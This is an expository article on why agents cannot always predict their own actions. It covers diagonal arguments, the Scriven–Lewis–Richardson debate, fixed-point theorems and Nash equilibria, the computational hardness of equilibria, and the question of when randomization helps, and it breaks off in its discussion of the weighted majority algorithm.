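# Randomness and derandomization in agents that must predict themselves

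## Why can an agent fail to predict itself?

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own output before it produces that output. The topic draws on logic, game theory and the theory of computation, and it comes up whenever an agent plans in a world that contains the agent. An agent's self-model is the part of its world model that describes the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and never has to think about the brain that does the playing. Self-prediction becomes more pressing when there are other agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the learning agents forecast their own actions together with their observations, partly because the agents around them are forecasting those actions too.

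An agent can fail to predict itself because it can act on a forecast of its own behavior and thereby make the forecast false. One remedy is to randomize, but then the agent can only assign a probability to its next act. Randomizing also raises the question of derandomization, which is whether a deterministic procedure could do the same job with comparable computing resources.

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the other, the mismatcher, wins it if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. Both are deterministic, meaning that the code and the input fix the output, so there is a fact about what each will play. Suppose the matcher will play heads.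 The mismatcher can work this out from the code and will play tails. But the matcher can work that out too and will therefore play tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the matcher will play tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. Neither heads nor tails is a stable prediction of the matcher's move, and the same is true of the mismatcher's. Each program is trying to predict its opponent, but the opponent's move depends on a prediction of the program's own move, so each program must also predict itself.

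Game theorists compare moves under uncertainty by their expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A matcher who gives the opponent's heads a probability of 0.8, and who cares only about the money, expects 80 cents from heads and 20 cents from tails, so plays heads. The probability may reflect the matcher's doubts or come from the opponent's design. A randomized program reads random bits as well as its input, so its output has a probability distribution. It can draw fresh bits for every choice, or it can draw one short string, the seed, at the start and derive all its random-looking choices from that. Classical game theory avoids the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting each player toss a fair coin.

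### Programs that contain their own source code

Someone had to give the two programs each other's code, but a program can get its own code without help. How it can do this isn't obvious, because a program that simply quoted its whole text would have to quote the quotation as well, and so on without end.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) gets around this. Jones (2013) restates it for programmers in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*. For every program p with two inputs, there is a program p\* with one input such that running p\* on any data d gives the same result as running p on the pair (p\*, d). A programmer can therefore write p assuming that its first input will be the text of the finished program, and the theorem provides a p\* that makes this assumption true.

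The proof uses a specialiser, which takes a program's text and a value and returns the text of a new program with that value already filled in as the first input.

```
step(q, d):
    me = specialise(q, q)
    return p(me, d)

p_star = specialise(step, step)
```

Running `p_star` on d amounts to running `step` with the text of `step` as its first input. The first line of `step` then computes `specialise(step, step)`, which is `p_star`, so the variable `me` holds the full text of the running program. If p returns its first input, `p_star` returns its own text. If p compares its two inputs, `p_star` returns 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Programmers call this technique quining. It requires very little computation, and Jones carries it out in a language with no loops or tests, where every program runs in constant time.

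### The diagonal argument

A diagonal argument defeats a proposed predictor by building a program that does the opposite of the prediction. Let `predict` be any deterministic program that takes the text of another program and always halts with either "heads" or "tails". Now consider this program:

```
contrary():
    me = own source code      # by the recursion theorem
    if predict(me) == "heads":
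        return "tails"
    else:
        return "heads"
```

`contrary` is a valid program. It can include a copy of `predict`, which is itself a program, and the recursion theorem lets it refer to its own source code as `me`. Since `predict` always halts, `contrary` does too. `contrary` outputs tails if `predict` forecasts heads for it, and vice versa, so `predict` is wrong about `contrary`. The argument doesn't depend on how `predict` works, so making `predict` cleverer or faster wouldn't help.

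*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a proposed laboratory experiment. A controller runs the predictor on a description of the experiment in progress, with a fixed deadline for the forecast. It then sets the phase in an optical interferometer to 0 or π so that a single photon arrives at the detector that the forecast ruled out. Although the apparatus is quantum-mechanical, the failure of prediction does not depend on quantum mechanics. In the ideal case the photon's destination is certain once the phase is set, and ordinary reversible computing hardware would in principle work as well. The theorem does require that the forecast can affect the act during the same run. Wani and colleagues propose control systems that prevent this but lose some flexibility. These systems can still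 log the description of the current run or use it to set up later runs.

The argument proves that for every predictor of this kind there is a program that the predictor gets wrong. It does not prove that there is a program that every predictor gets wrong. `contrary` contains one particular `predict`, and its output is one particular word. A second predictor can run `contrary`, wait for it to halt, and report the result correctly. (The second predictor will have a contrary program of its own, of course.)

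This leaves plenty of room for successful prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will show and then shows the other. An intelligence outside the universe that knew the laws and the starting conditions could forecast what the device will do, because that forecast would never become one of the device's inputs. A predictor inside the universe can also succeed, provided the forecast stays hidden until the choice is over. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine scientists who scan a cook's apartment and brain in the evening, lock the data and a computer in a safe, and let the computer simulate what he will make for breakfast. The scientists show the cook the result only after he has decided, so he cannot defy it, and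 the result can be correct whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast.

A predictor can also avoid error by returning no answer. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, applies this idea to an agent that chooses by proving theorems about the consequences of its actions. The agent first runs its own proof system for a set number of steps and does the opposite of anything the system proves about the coming action. If the system proves only true statements, it will never prove such a statement in that time, so the agent never has to do the opposite. Vladimir_Nesov wants to prevent such proofs because an agent that has already proved it will not take an action can derive any consequence from the assumption that it does, which makes comparing the options worthless.

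### Regress and running time

An agent that runs its own code to predict itself, instead of using a separate predictor, never gets an answer. Its code includes the instruction to run its code, so each simulated agent starts another simulation and none of them finishes. The same thing happens to the two programs in Matching Pennies if each runs the other.

However cleverly an agent is programmed, it cannot finish a complete step-by-step simulation of itself in time to act on the result. Suppose the agent acts after t steps. Simulating all of them takes at least t steps, and acting on the result takes at least one more. So t would have to be at least t + 1, which is impossible.

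In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, the economist Ken Binmore supposes that two machines exchange their Gödel numbers, which are numerical codes for their programs, before playing a game. A universal machine, one that can run any program, can then predict its opponent. But according to Binmore, it cannot predict its opponents without error while also playing the game itself, and in this sense perfect rationality is unattainable. Fallenstein and colleagues add that even with a device for deciding which ordinary programs halt, the players could not, in general, predict opponents that have the same device.

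Random stopping can end the loop. If each program has some chance of acting without simulating the others, the chain of simulations will eventually end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that, under stated conditions, such programs halt with probability one, but also that their expected running time can be infinite. Nesting is slow even when it is certain to end. Jones reports an attempt to compute factorials with a program produced by the recursion theorem. The interpreter ended up interpreting itself n levels deep, and the running time grew exponentially where one would have expected linear growth.

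An agent can also avoid the regress by simulating only its decision routine and not the simulator, but time then becomes the obstacle. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) gives every decision-maker a time limit T, which may depend on the length of the problem, and counts a failure to answer by then as a "no". If some general method could report within T what any decision-maker will answer to any question, one could build a decision-maker that applies the method to itself and reverses the result, also within T. The method would get this decision-maker's answer wrong. So any fully general method must sometimes take longer than the decision it forecasts. The time it needs is still finite, and Lloyd cites a result of Hartmanis and Stearns that the reversed answers can be computed in time proportional to T².

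Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself, and that this explains why people feel free even if their brains are deterministic. This goes somewhat beyond the proof, which shows only that any method that works for every decision-maker must be slow in some cases. A decision routine full of wasted steps may have a shortcut, and a habitual choice certainly does. For example, Lloyd writes that he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known he would.

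### Scriven and the reply of Lewis and Richardson

Philosophers had argued about all this in the 1960s, with people in place of programs. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, set out to show that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much psychology advances. His argument has a predictor and a chooser, and it places three conditions on the chooser:

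- The chooser is rational and is able to take any of at least two options.
- The chooser cares more about falsifying the prediction than about any difference between the options.
- The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can work out its consequences before the moment of choice.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take option A. By the third condition, the chooser can derive this too, and by the second, the chooser will then take a different option. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

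Announcing a forecast was already known to risk spoiling it, but Scriven argued that keeping it secret does not help when the chooser wants to defy it, because the chooser can reconstruct it. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He applied the argument to computers as well, since the motive to defy a forecast is easy to program, and he counted an agent predicting its own decision as a special case. He did not conclude that determinism is false, because he held that determinism requires only that a choice can be explained exactly after it has happened.

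*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) replied that Scriven's argument rests on a hidden premise. The predictor needs enough calculation to follow the chooser's deliberation to its end, and the chooser, called the avoider, needs enough to duplicate the predictor's calculation. The amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts lets both finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. His argument needs this premise because, if the predictor can't finish, the failure shows only that this predictor was not equipped for this avoider. If the avoider can't finish, there is no failure, because the avoider never learns which prediction to defy.

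The premise that a predictor and an avoider can both do enough calculation against each other is easy to accept by mistake. It does not follow from the fact that some predictor can do enough against any given avoider, and some avoider can do enough against any given predictor. Lewis and Richardson find no reason to believe the premise, and they count the strange conclusion it leads to as a reason to reject it. They do not offer a separate disproof, but the step count given earlier disproves the premise for parties that work by step-by-step simulation. Each would need to do at least as much calculation as the other, and the avoider needs one more step in order to act.

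Lewis and Richardson also consider one way to rescue the predictor and one way to rescue the avoider. The predictor can't succeed by reaching a prediction and then reversing it, as many people first suggest, because the avoider duplicates every reversal and defies the final result. Scriven might posit an avoider with no limit on calculation, who waits to choose until the predictor has either finished or proved unable to finish. But then predictors can be unlimited too, and when two unlimited parties meet without the Compatibility Premise, neither ever stops calculating. Lewis and Richardson allow any finite limit on calculation, however high, but not endless calculation.

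The reply seems right. Scriven's argument still supports the weaker claim that every predictor has some avoider it cannot predict. Lewis and Richardson accept this claim, and the diagonal argument establishes it for programs. The program `contrary` is an avoider with enough steps to finish running `predict`, but `predict` doesn't have enough steps to finish running `contrary`. Dorst, who reviews the later debate, thinks we still need to explain why a perfect predictor inside the world cannot coexist with a device that inverts its forecasts. His own answer depends on what laws of nature are.

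### Chance and ignorance

Neither Scriven's avoider nor the program `contrary` uses randomness. Scriven also discusses a person who lets a quantum randomizer choose among n options, which leaves the predictor one chance in n of being right. Lewis and Richardson treat that strategy as a separate matter, because it makes the person exactly as unpredictable as the randomizer. Lloyd also says that the unpredictability in his theorems does not come from indeterminism.

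An agent's action can be uncertain for two reasons. It may depend on genuine chance, like a coin toss, in which case complete knowledge of the coin and unlimited time to think still yield only a probability. Or it may follow from facts already known, but through a calculation nobody has finished. Most people could not say offhand whether the hundreds digit of 7,919 × 6,841 is odd or even, and might well accept a bet at even odds, but anyone with a pencil can work out that the digit is 8 without learning any new fact about the world. Philosophers and computer scientists call this second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty, and a deterministic agent faces it when it has its own source code but has not finished running it.

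Before a program draws its seed at random, an observer can at best assign probabilities to its next act. Once it has drawn the seed, an observer who has the code, the seed and enough time can compute every choice the program will make. In Matching Pennies, this difference determines who can exploit whom. A fair coin tossed at the moment of play protects a player against any opponent, while a choice computed from a seed already drawn protects only against opponents who cannot compute it before they have to move.

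## How do probabilities make a consistent self-prediction possible?

The program `contrary` makes its predictor wrong because the predictor can make only two forecasts and `contrary` does the opposite of each. A predictor that can also answer with a probability, such as 0.3 or 0.7, can make many more forecasts, and one of them may still be true after the agent acts on it.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to act, and let q be its self-prediction, the probability it assigns to acting. Because this prediction can influence the choice, the agent's actual probability of acting depends on q. We write this probability as r(q), where r is the agent's response function. The self-prediction is consistent if r(q) = q, which means that q is a fixed point of r.

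Consider someone who is less likely to do a chore the surer they are that they will do it. If they are certain they won't, they feel guilty and do it with probability 0.9. If they are certain they will, they relax and do it with probability 0.3. Neither forecast matches the probability it produces. If the probability changes linearly between these two cases, a forecast of q leads them to do the chore with probability r(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q. Solving q = 0.9 − 0.6q gives q = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625, so a person who forecasts 0.5625 will do the chore with exactly that probability. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produces leads to the same number. Starting from 0.9, the corrected forecasts are 0.36, 0.684, 0.490 and 0.606, and the error shrinks by 40% at every step.

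Now consider an agent that acts if q is below 1/2 and otherwise does not. This is `contrary` rewritten for probabilistic forecasts. The agent always acts with probability 0 or 1, so only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be consistent. But a forecast of 0 makes it act and a forecast of 1 stops it, so the rule has no fixed point. Letting the predictor use probabilities does not help if the agent responds to every forecast deterministically.

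The rule might come from the agent's interests, though. Perhaps acting benefits the agent when q is below 1/2, harms it when q is above 1/2, and makes no difference at exactly 1/2. At 1/2, every probability of acting is therefore equally good. If we allow them all, 1/2 becomes a consistent forecast, because acting with probability 1/2 is one of the permitted responses. The agent still has to pick that response. If it never acts when q is 1/2, or acts with probability 0.6, the forecast is wrong again.

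Smoothing out the jump also works. Suppose the agent acts for certain when q is below 0.49, never when q is above 0.51, and with a probability that falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. The forecast 0.5 is then consistent. But a forecast of 0.501 gives an actual probability of 0.45, so repeated correction, which worked for the chore, now drives the forecast away from 0.5.

### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

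The chore has a consistent forecast because its response function r is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Every continuous r has a fixed point, where the actual probability r(q) equals the forecast q. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, r(q) − q is at least zero at q = 0 and at most zero at q = 1. Without a jump, it must equal zero for some q.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions, so it covers an agent with many options, or many agents whose forecasts affect one another. It states that a continuous function from a set to itself has a fixed point if the set is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If any condition fails, there may be no fixed point. The function that halves every number between 0 and 1 has no fixed point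 if 0 is excluded. The function that adds 1 has none on the number line, which is unbounded. A quarter turn moves every point on a ring, which is not convex. The set containing only "heads" and "tails" isn't convex either, and `contrary` swaps its two members. Allowing probabilities makes the set convex by adding all the points between them.

Kakutani's theorem handles ties by allowing a function to assign a set of permitted responses to each point. A fixed point is then a point that belongs to its own set. The domain must meet Brouwer's conditions, every set of responses must be non-empty and convex, and the graph must be closed. A closed graph means that if a sequence of forecasts converges, and a sequence of permitted responses to them also converges, the limiting response is permitted at the limiting forecast.

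Under the threshold rule, if the only permitted response at 1/2 is not to act, the graph isn't closed, because the agent acts for certain at every probability just below 1/2 but isn't allowed to act at 1/2 itself. Permitting the responses 0 and 1 at 1/2 closes the graph, but the set {0, 1} isn't convex and doesn't contain 1/2, so there is still no fixed point. Permitting every probability from 0 to 1 meets both conditions and makes 1/2 a fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. These oracles answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that have access to the same oracle.

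### Public predictions

Social scientists faced the same problem with published forecasts. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, two papers used Brouwer's theorem to counter this argument. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls that affect the vote, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with markets.

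*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes how a public forecast can affect the market price it predicts. Suppliers plan according to the price they expect, and the published forecast P affects that expectation, so the actual price is a function of the forecast, p = R(P). A public forecast P\* is correct if R(P\*) = P\*, and such a value exists if R is continuous and bounded. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction, one that nobody publishes.

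That seems too optimistic about the forecaster. Finding P\* requires knowing R, and therefore how far suppliers will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast can exist that no forecaster ever finds. Perdomo likewise points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but left open how to find it efficiently. An agent with its own source code is better placed, at least when nobody else is involved. If its decision routine takes the forecast as an input, the agent can run the routine on trial values of q and read off r(q).

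The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. He is right about a single deterministic chooser, whose response jumps from one end of the scale to the other. In a large electorate the jumps are small. If voters switch sides one at a time as the published forecast rises, some forecast will be within one vote of the result. A single agent's choice can't change in such small steps, so the agent needs to randomize.

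A consistent prediction may also fail to exist for other reasons. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied whole economies under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### Mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

In a game, each player's response also depends on forecasts of the other players. A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

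In a lopsided version of Matching Pennies, the matcher wins 3 dollars if both coins show heads, 1 dollar if both show tails, and nothing if they differ. The mismatcher pays whatever the matcher wins.

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 3 | 0 |
| Matcher plays tails | 0 | 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, since one player would always gain by switching. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability y. The matcher then expects 3y from heads and 1 − y from tails, which are equal when y = 1/4. If y were higher, the matcher would always play heads, and if it were lower, always tails. The mismatcher could exploit either. Now let x be the matcher's probability of heads. The mismatcher expects to lose 3x by playing heads and 1 − x by playing tails, which are equal when x = 1/4. So in equilibrium both players choose heads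 a quarter of the time. Both coins show heads with probability 1/16 and tails with probability 9/16, so the matcher wins 3 × 1/16 + 1 × 9/16 = 3/4 of a dollar on average.

The matcher rarely plays the move with the big prize because each player's mixture depends on the *other* player's payoffs. It has to leave that other player with nothing to exploit. If the mismatcher lost only 1 dollar on either kind of match while the matcher's winnings stayed the same, the matcher would play heads half the time and the mismatcher would still play heads a quarter of the time.

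The matcher can also treat this as a problem of self-prediction. Suppose the mismatcher can work out x but not the result of the toss. If x is below 1/4, the mismatcher's best move is heads, so the matcher wants to play heads for certain. If x is above 1/4, the mismatcher's best move is tails, so the matcher wants to play tails for certain. This is the same threshold rule as before, with the threshold at 1/4.

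Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. One list of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. Payoffs are averages weighted by probabilities, so a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, and the set of lists that counter a given list is therefore convex. Payoffs also vary continuously with the probabilities, so the countering relation has a closed graph. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some list counters itself. Nash credited David Gale with the suggestion to use this theorem.

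A year later, Nash (1951) gave a proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* using Brouwer's theorem and a rule for adjusting the strategies. The rule calculates how much each player would gain by switching entirely to each action, counting a loss as zero. It adds each gain to that action's current probability, then divides by 1 plus the player's total gains so that the probabilities sum to 1. If both players in the lopsided game start with fair coins, the matcher averages 1 but would average 1.5 by always playing heads, a gain of 0.5. The matcher's probability of heads therefore rises to (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5 = 2/3. By the same rule, the mismatcher's falls to 1/3.

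This adjustment is continuous, so some list of strategies stays the same under it. That list must be an equilibrium. Among the actions a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other action had a positive gain, the division would shrink the probability of the zero-gain action, and the list would change. Since the list stays the same, no action has a positive gain, and nobody can do better by switching. The proof does not show that repeating the adjustment leads to the equilibrium.

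### Why would a player mix in the right proportions?

Nash also showed that a player in equilibrium uses an action only if it is a best reply, so all the actions in the mixture have the same expected payoff. A matcher who is sure that the mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/4 expects 3/4 from heads, tails or any mixture of the two. The equilibrium requires the matcher to play heads with probability exactly 1/4, but the matcher has no preference for that probability over any other.

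One reply is that mixing protects the matcher. By playing heads a quarter of the time, the matcher secures an average of 3/4 whatever the mismatcher does, while a fair coin secures only 1/2 and a predictable move secures nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) justifies randomizing on the grounds that the choice should be unpredictable "even to yourself". This is a good reason when one player's gain is the other's loss and the opponent may be a good predictor. But randomizing does not help a matcher who already holds the equilibrium belief about the mismatcher, and in other kinds of game an equilibrium mixture may not protect the player who uses it.

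Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered another answer, which game theorists call purification. Each player's payoffs vary slightly at random, and only that player sees the variation. Each player then almost always has a strictly best action and takes it, but the choice looks random to the others.

In the lopsided game, suppose each player gets a private bonus for playing heads, drawn evenly from 0 to 10 cents and independently of the other's. In equilibrium, the matcher plays heads when the bonus exceeds about 7.3 cents, which has probability 0.269, and the mismatcher does so when the bonus exceeds about 7.7 cents, which has probability 0.232. With bonuses of at most 1 cent, the probabilities are 0.252 and 0.248, and both approach 1/4 as the bonuses shrink. Neither player tosses a coin, and each is indifferent only in the rare case that the bonus is exactly at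 the cut-off.

Purification explains the proportions, but it needs a source of hidden variation, such as people's moods and private circumstances. A deterministic program has nothing hidden from an opponent who has both its code and its input, so the original contradiction returns. With purification, the randomness comes from the player's circumstances rather than its decision. A player who has seen the bonus therefore knows what it will do, while an opponent who knows just the range of bonuses can only assign heads a probability of 0.269.

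Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' conjecture about what that player will do, so no player has to randomize. The matcher may know that it will play heads, as long as the mismatcher gives this a probability of 1/4. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures.

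Suppose the mismatcher thinks the matcher might play heads. Because the mismatcher knows that the matcher is rational, and knows the matcher's payoffs and conjecture, heads must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same holds for every other move to which either player's conjecture gives a positive probability, and this is Nash's condition for an equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players start from the same prior probabilities and that their conjectures be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

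On this reading, indifference is harmless because nobody has to carry out a mixture. But the theorem assumes that players know each other's conjectures and does not explain how they come to know them. The handbook chapter *Epistemic Game Theory* says such assumptions are often very strong and hard to regard as a justification for Nash equilibrium, and suggests that theories of learning may provide a better one. The belief reading also suits only agents that are opaque to each other, because a mismatcher that can run a deterministic matcher's code before choosing will give heads a probability of 1 or 0, not 1/4.

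### When several predictions are consistent

The chore had one consistent forecast because the person's probability of acting fell as the forecast rose. When a higher forecast makes the act more likely, there can be several consistent forecasts. Suppose someone starts a long training plan only if they think they will probably finish it, and always finishes what they start. If they forecast a probability of 0 of finishing, they don't start, so the forecast is correct. If they forecast 1, they start and finish, so that forecast is correct too. A forecast of 1/2 is also correct if they are allowed to randomize at that threshold, because they can then start with probability 1/2.

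If raising a forecast never lowers any of the actual probabilities, then by a theorem of Tarski there is a greatest and a least consistent forecast, even if the response jumps. Only downward jumps, like the one in the threshold rule, can leave a single agent without a consistent forecast.

Palacio-Vera describes a population of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. A public forecast that is fully believed can be correct even though no correct private forecast was possible, because announcing it determines what happens. A self-predictor with several fixed points is similar. Its payoffs and decision rule don't determine what it will do until a forecast is selected, and it can't select one by accuracy, since all the candidates are accurate. The order in which it searches for a forecast can therefore determine its decision. A program that searches upward from 0 will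 predict that it won't train, and then it won't, while one that searches downward from 1 will train.

An agent that can find all its consistent forecasts could pick the one with the best outcome, but it would then be choosing, not just predicting. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass strict tests of consistency between predictions and outcomes while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes. Similarly, if the trainee forecasts 1/2 and tosses a coin to decide whether to start the plan, the forecast is consistent but doesn't help predict the toss, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would have been right every time.

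With several players there is also a problem of coordination. One of the examples in Nash's 1951 paper has these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second plays α | Second plays β |
|---|---|---|
| First plays a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| First plays b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

There are three equilibria. The players can settle on (a, α) or on (b, β), or the first can play a with probability 1/4 while the second plays α with probability 3/8. The mixed equilibrium gives each player an average of −1/4, which is worse for both than either of the others. The first player's mixture doesn't guarantee even that average, which would drop to −2.75 if the second always played α. Both (a, α) and (b, β) are consistent predictions if the players share them, but if the first player predicts (a, α) and the second predicts (b, β), they end up at (a, β) and get −1 and −4. Nash remarked that empirical tests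 showed a tendency toward (a, α), which his definition of equilibrium does not explain.

This mishap can't occur in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because there the players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, with the same average payoffs. *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* gives a new proof of Wilson's (1971) theorem that, apart from degenerate cases, a game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. A typical game with more than one equilibrium therefore has at least three.

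### The cost of finding a fixed point

A consistent forecast is easy to find for a single yes-or-no act with a continuous response function r. If r(1/2) is above 1/2, there is a consistent forecast in the upper half of the range, and otherwise there is one in the lower half. Repeating the test at the midpoint of each remaining interval locates a consistent forecast to within a millionth after twenty halvings. Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are also manageable, because linear programming solves them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the game.

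Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games. The problem is complete for a class called PPAD, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The standard PPAD problem is End-of-Line. It involves a huge collection of points, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a short program that computes the neighbors of any point. The task is to start from a point where a line begins and find another point where a line begins or ends. Such a point must exist because the collection is finite, so the first line has to end somewhere. Following the arrows will find that end, but if the points have names n bits long, the line can contain up to 2ⁿ points.

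Complexity theorists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. That is unlikely to work here. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) explain in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* that if an NP-hard problem always had a solution that was quick to check, then NP would equal co-NP. Whenever a puzzle had no solution, there would then be a short proof of that, which few researchers believe.

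The evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions from which researchers have derived this hardness, including the assumed difficulty of certain lattice problems and of the Diffie–Hellman problem, on which some encryption rests. All these problems would be easy if P equaled NP. Fleming and colleagues have proved, with no further assumption, that PPAD is hard on average when every party can consult a random function. A solver that consults the function only polynomially many times has a negligible chance of success. No real program has access to a truly random function, and it remains open whether standard cryptographic assumptions can replace it in this proof.

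The difficulty remains even for monotone responses, like the trainee's, when many forecasts interact. Batziou and colleagues show that if any one of several cryptographic assumptions holds, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the fixed points that Tarski's theorem guarantees.

An approximate equilibrium is somewhat easier to find. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. For two players with N actions each, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds one in about N^(log N/ε²) steps, which is faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that this is close to the best possible for almost the whole useful range of ε, given two conjectures about PPAD, one of which is that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time.

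These are worst-case and average-case results about large families of games, and an agent may well face only easy ones. But an agent that predicts itself by first solving for an equilibrium has no general guarantee of finishing in time, even though an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem.

Exact probabilities can also be hard to play. Choosing heads with probability 1/4 takes two tosses of a fair coin. Nash's 1951 paper includes a simplified three-person poker game with a single equilibrium, in which the first player, holding a high card, opens with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. This number is irrational. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states that equilibrium probabilities can be irrational even when all the payoffs are whole numbers. A program with a fair coin can still play such a probability exactly by treating its tosses as binary digits,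 comparing them one at a time with the number's binary expansion, and stopping at the first difference. This takes two tosses on average, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough.

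## When does a coin help a reasoner?

Randomizing can make an agent's forecast of itself consistent, but the agent also cares about how well it does, and there is a short argument that a coin never helps with that. Suppose the agent has options a₁, …, aₖ, which may be single actions or whole algorithms, and let U(aᵢ) be the expected utility of option aᵢ. If the agent picks aᵢ with probability pᵢ, its expected utility is

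p₁U(a₁) + … + pₖU(aₖ) ≤ (p₁ + … + pₖ) × max U = max U,

where max U is the expected utility of the best single option. In other words, an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. An agent that takes the best option every time does at least as well as one that mixes.

The proof is correct, so a coin can help only where one of the proof's assumptions fails. The proof assumes that the value of each option doesn't depend on the probabilities the agent uses, so nobody reacts to the randomizing itself. It also assumes that the agent can carry out every deterministic plan the coin might produce, and that finding the best plan takes no work.

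### Yudkowsky's case against randomness

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky generalized this in *Worse Than Random* (2008). He argued that if adding randomness improves an algorithm, some step must have been doing worse than random, and anyone who knows which step should be able to write a deterministic algorithm that outperforms the randomized one.

His main example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 forever will almost certainly never open it. A program that guesses at random needs 160,000 tries on average and has a 37% chance of failing in that many. A program that works through the combinations in order needs about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. Randomness is therefore an improvement only over a bad algorithm. If the lock chose a new combination before every try, all three programs would do equally well. So the random guesser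 beats the first program only because the combination stays the same, and the systematic program makes fuller use of this by never repeating a failed guess.

Yudkowsky allowed exceptions for intelligent adversaries and for problems where using all of one's knowledge would take more computation than it is worth. A day later he discussed an algorithm that seemed to be a counterexample because its randomized version has a provably better guarantee.

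### The weighted majority algorithm

The algorithm, due to Littlestone and Warmuth, combines the advice of n experts who make yes-or-no predictions. In the version in *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013), each expert predicts every morning whether a stock will rise or fall, and the algorithm then makes its own prediction. Nothing is assumed about the stock or how good the experts are, so there is no guarantee that the algorithm will make few mistakes, only that it won't make many more than the best expert.

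Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each day the algorithm adds up the weight behind each prediction and goes with the heavier side. When the result comes in, it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Let M be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes, m the number the best expert makes, and W the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, the experts who were wrong held at least half the weight, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of W. After M mistakes, W is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. But the best expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, so

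(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3), which is about 2.41(m + log₂ n).

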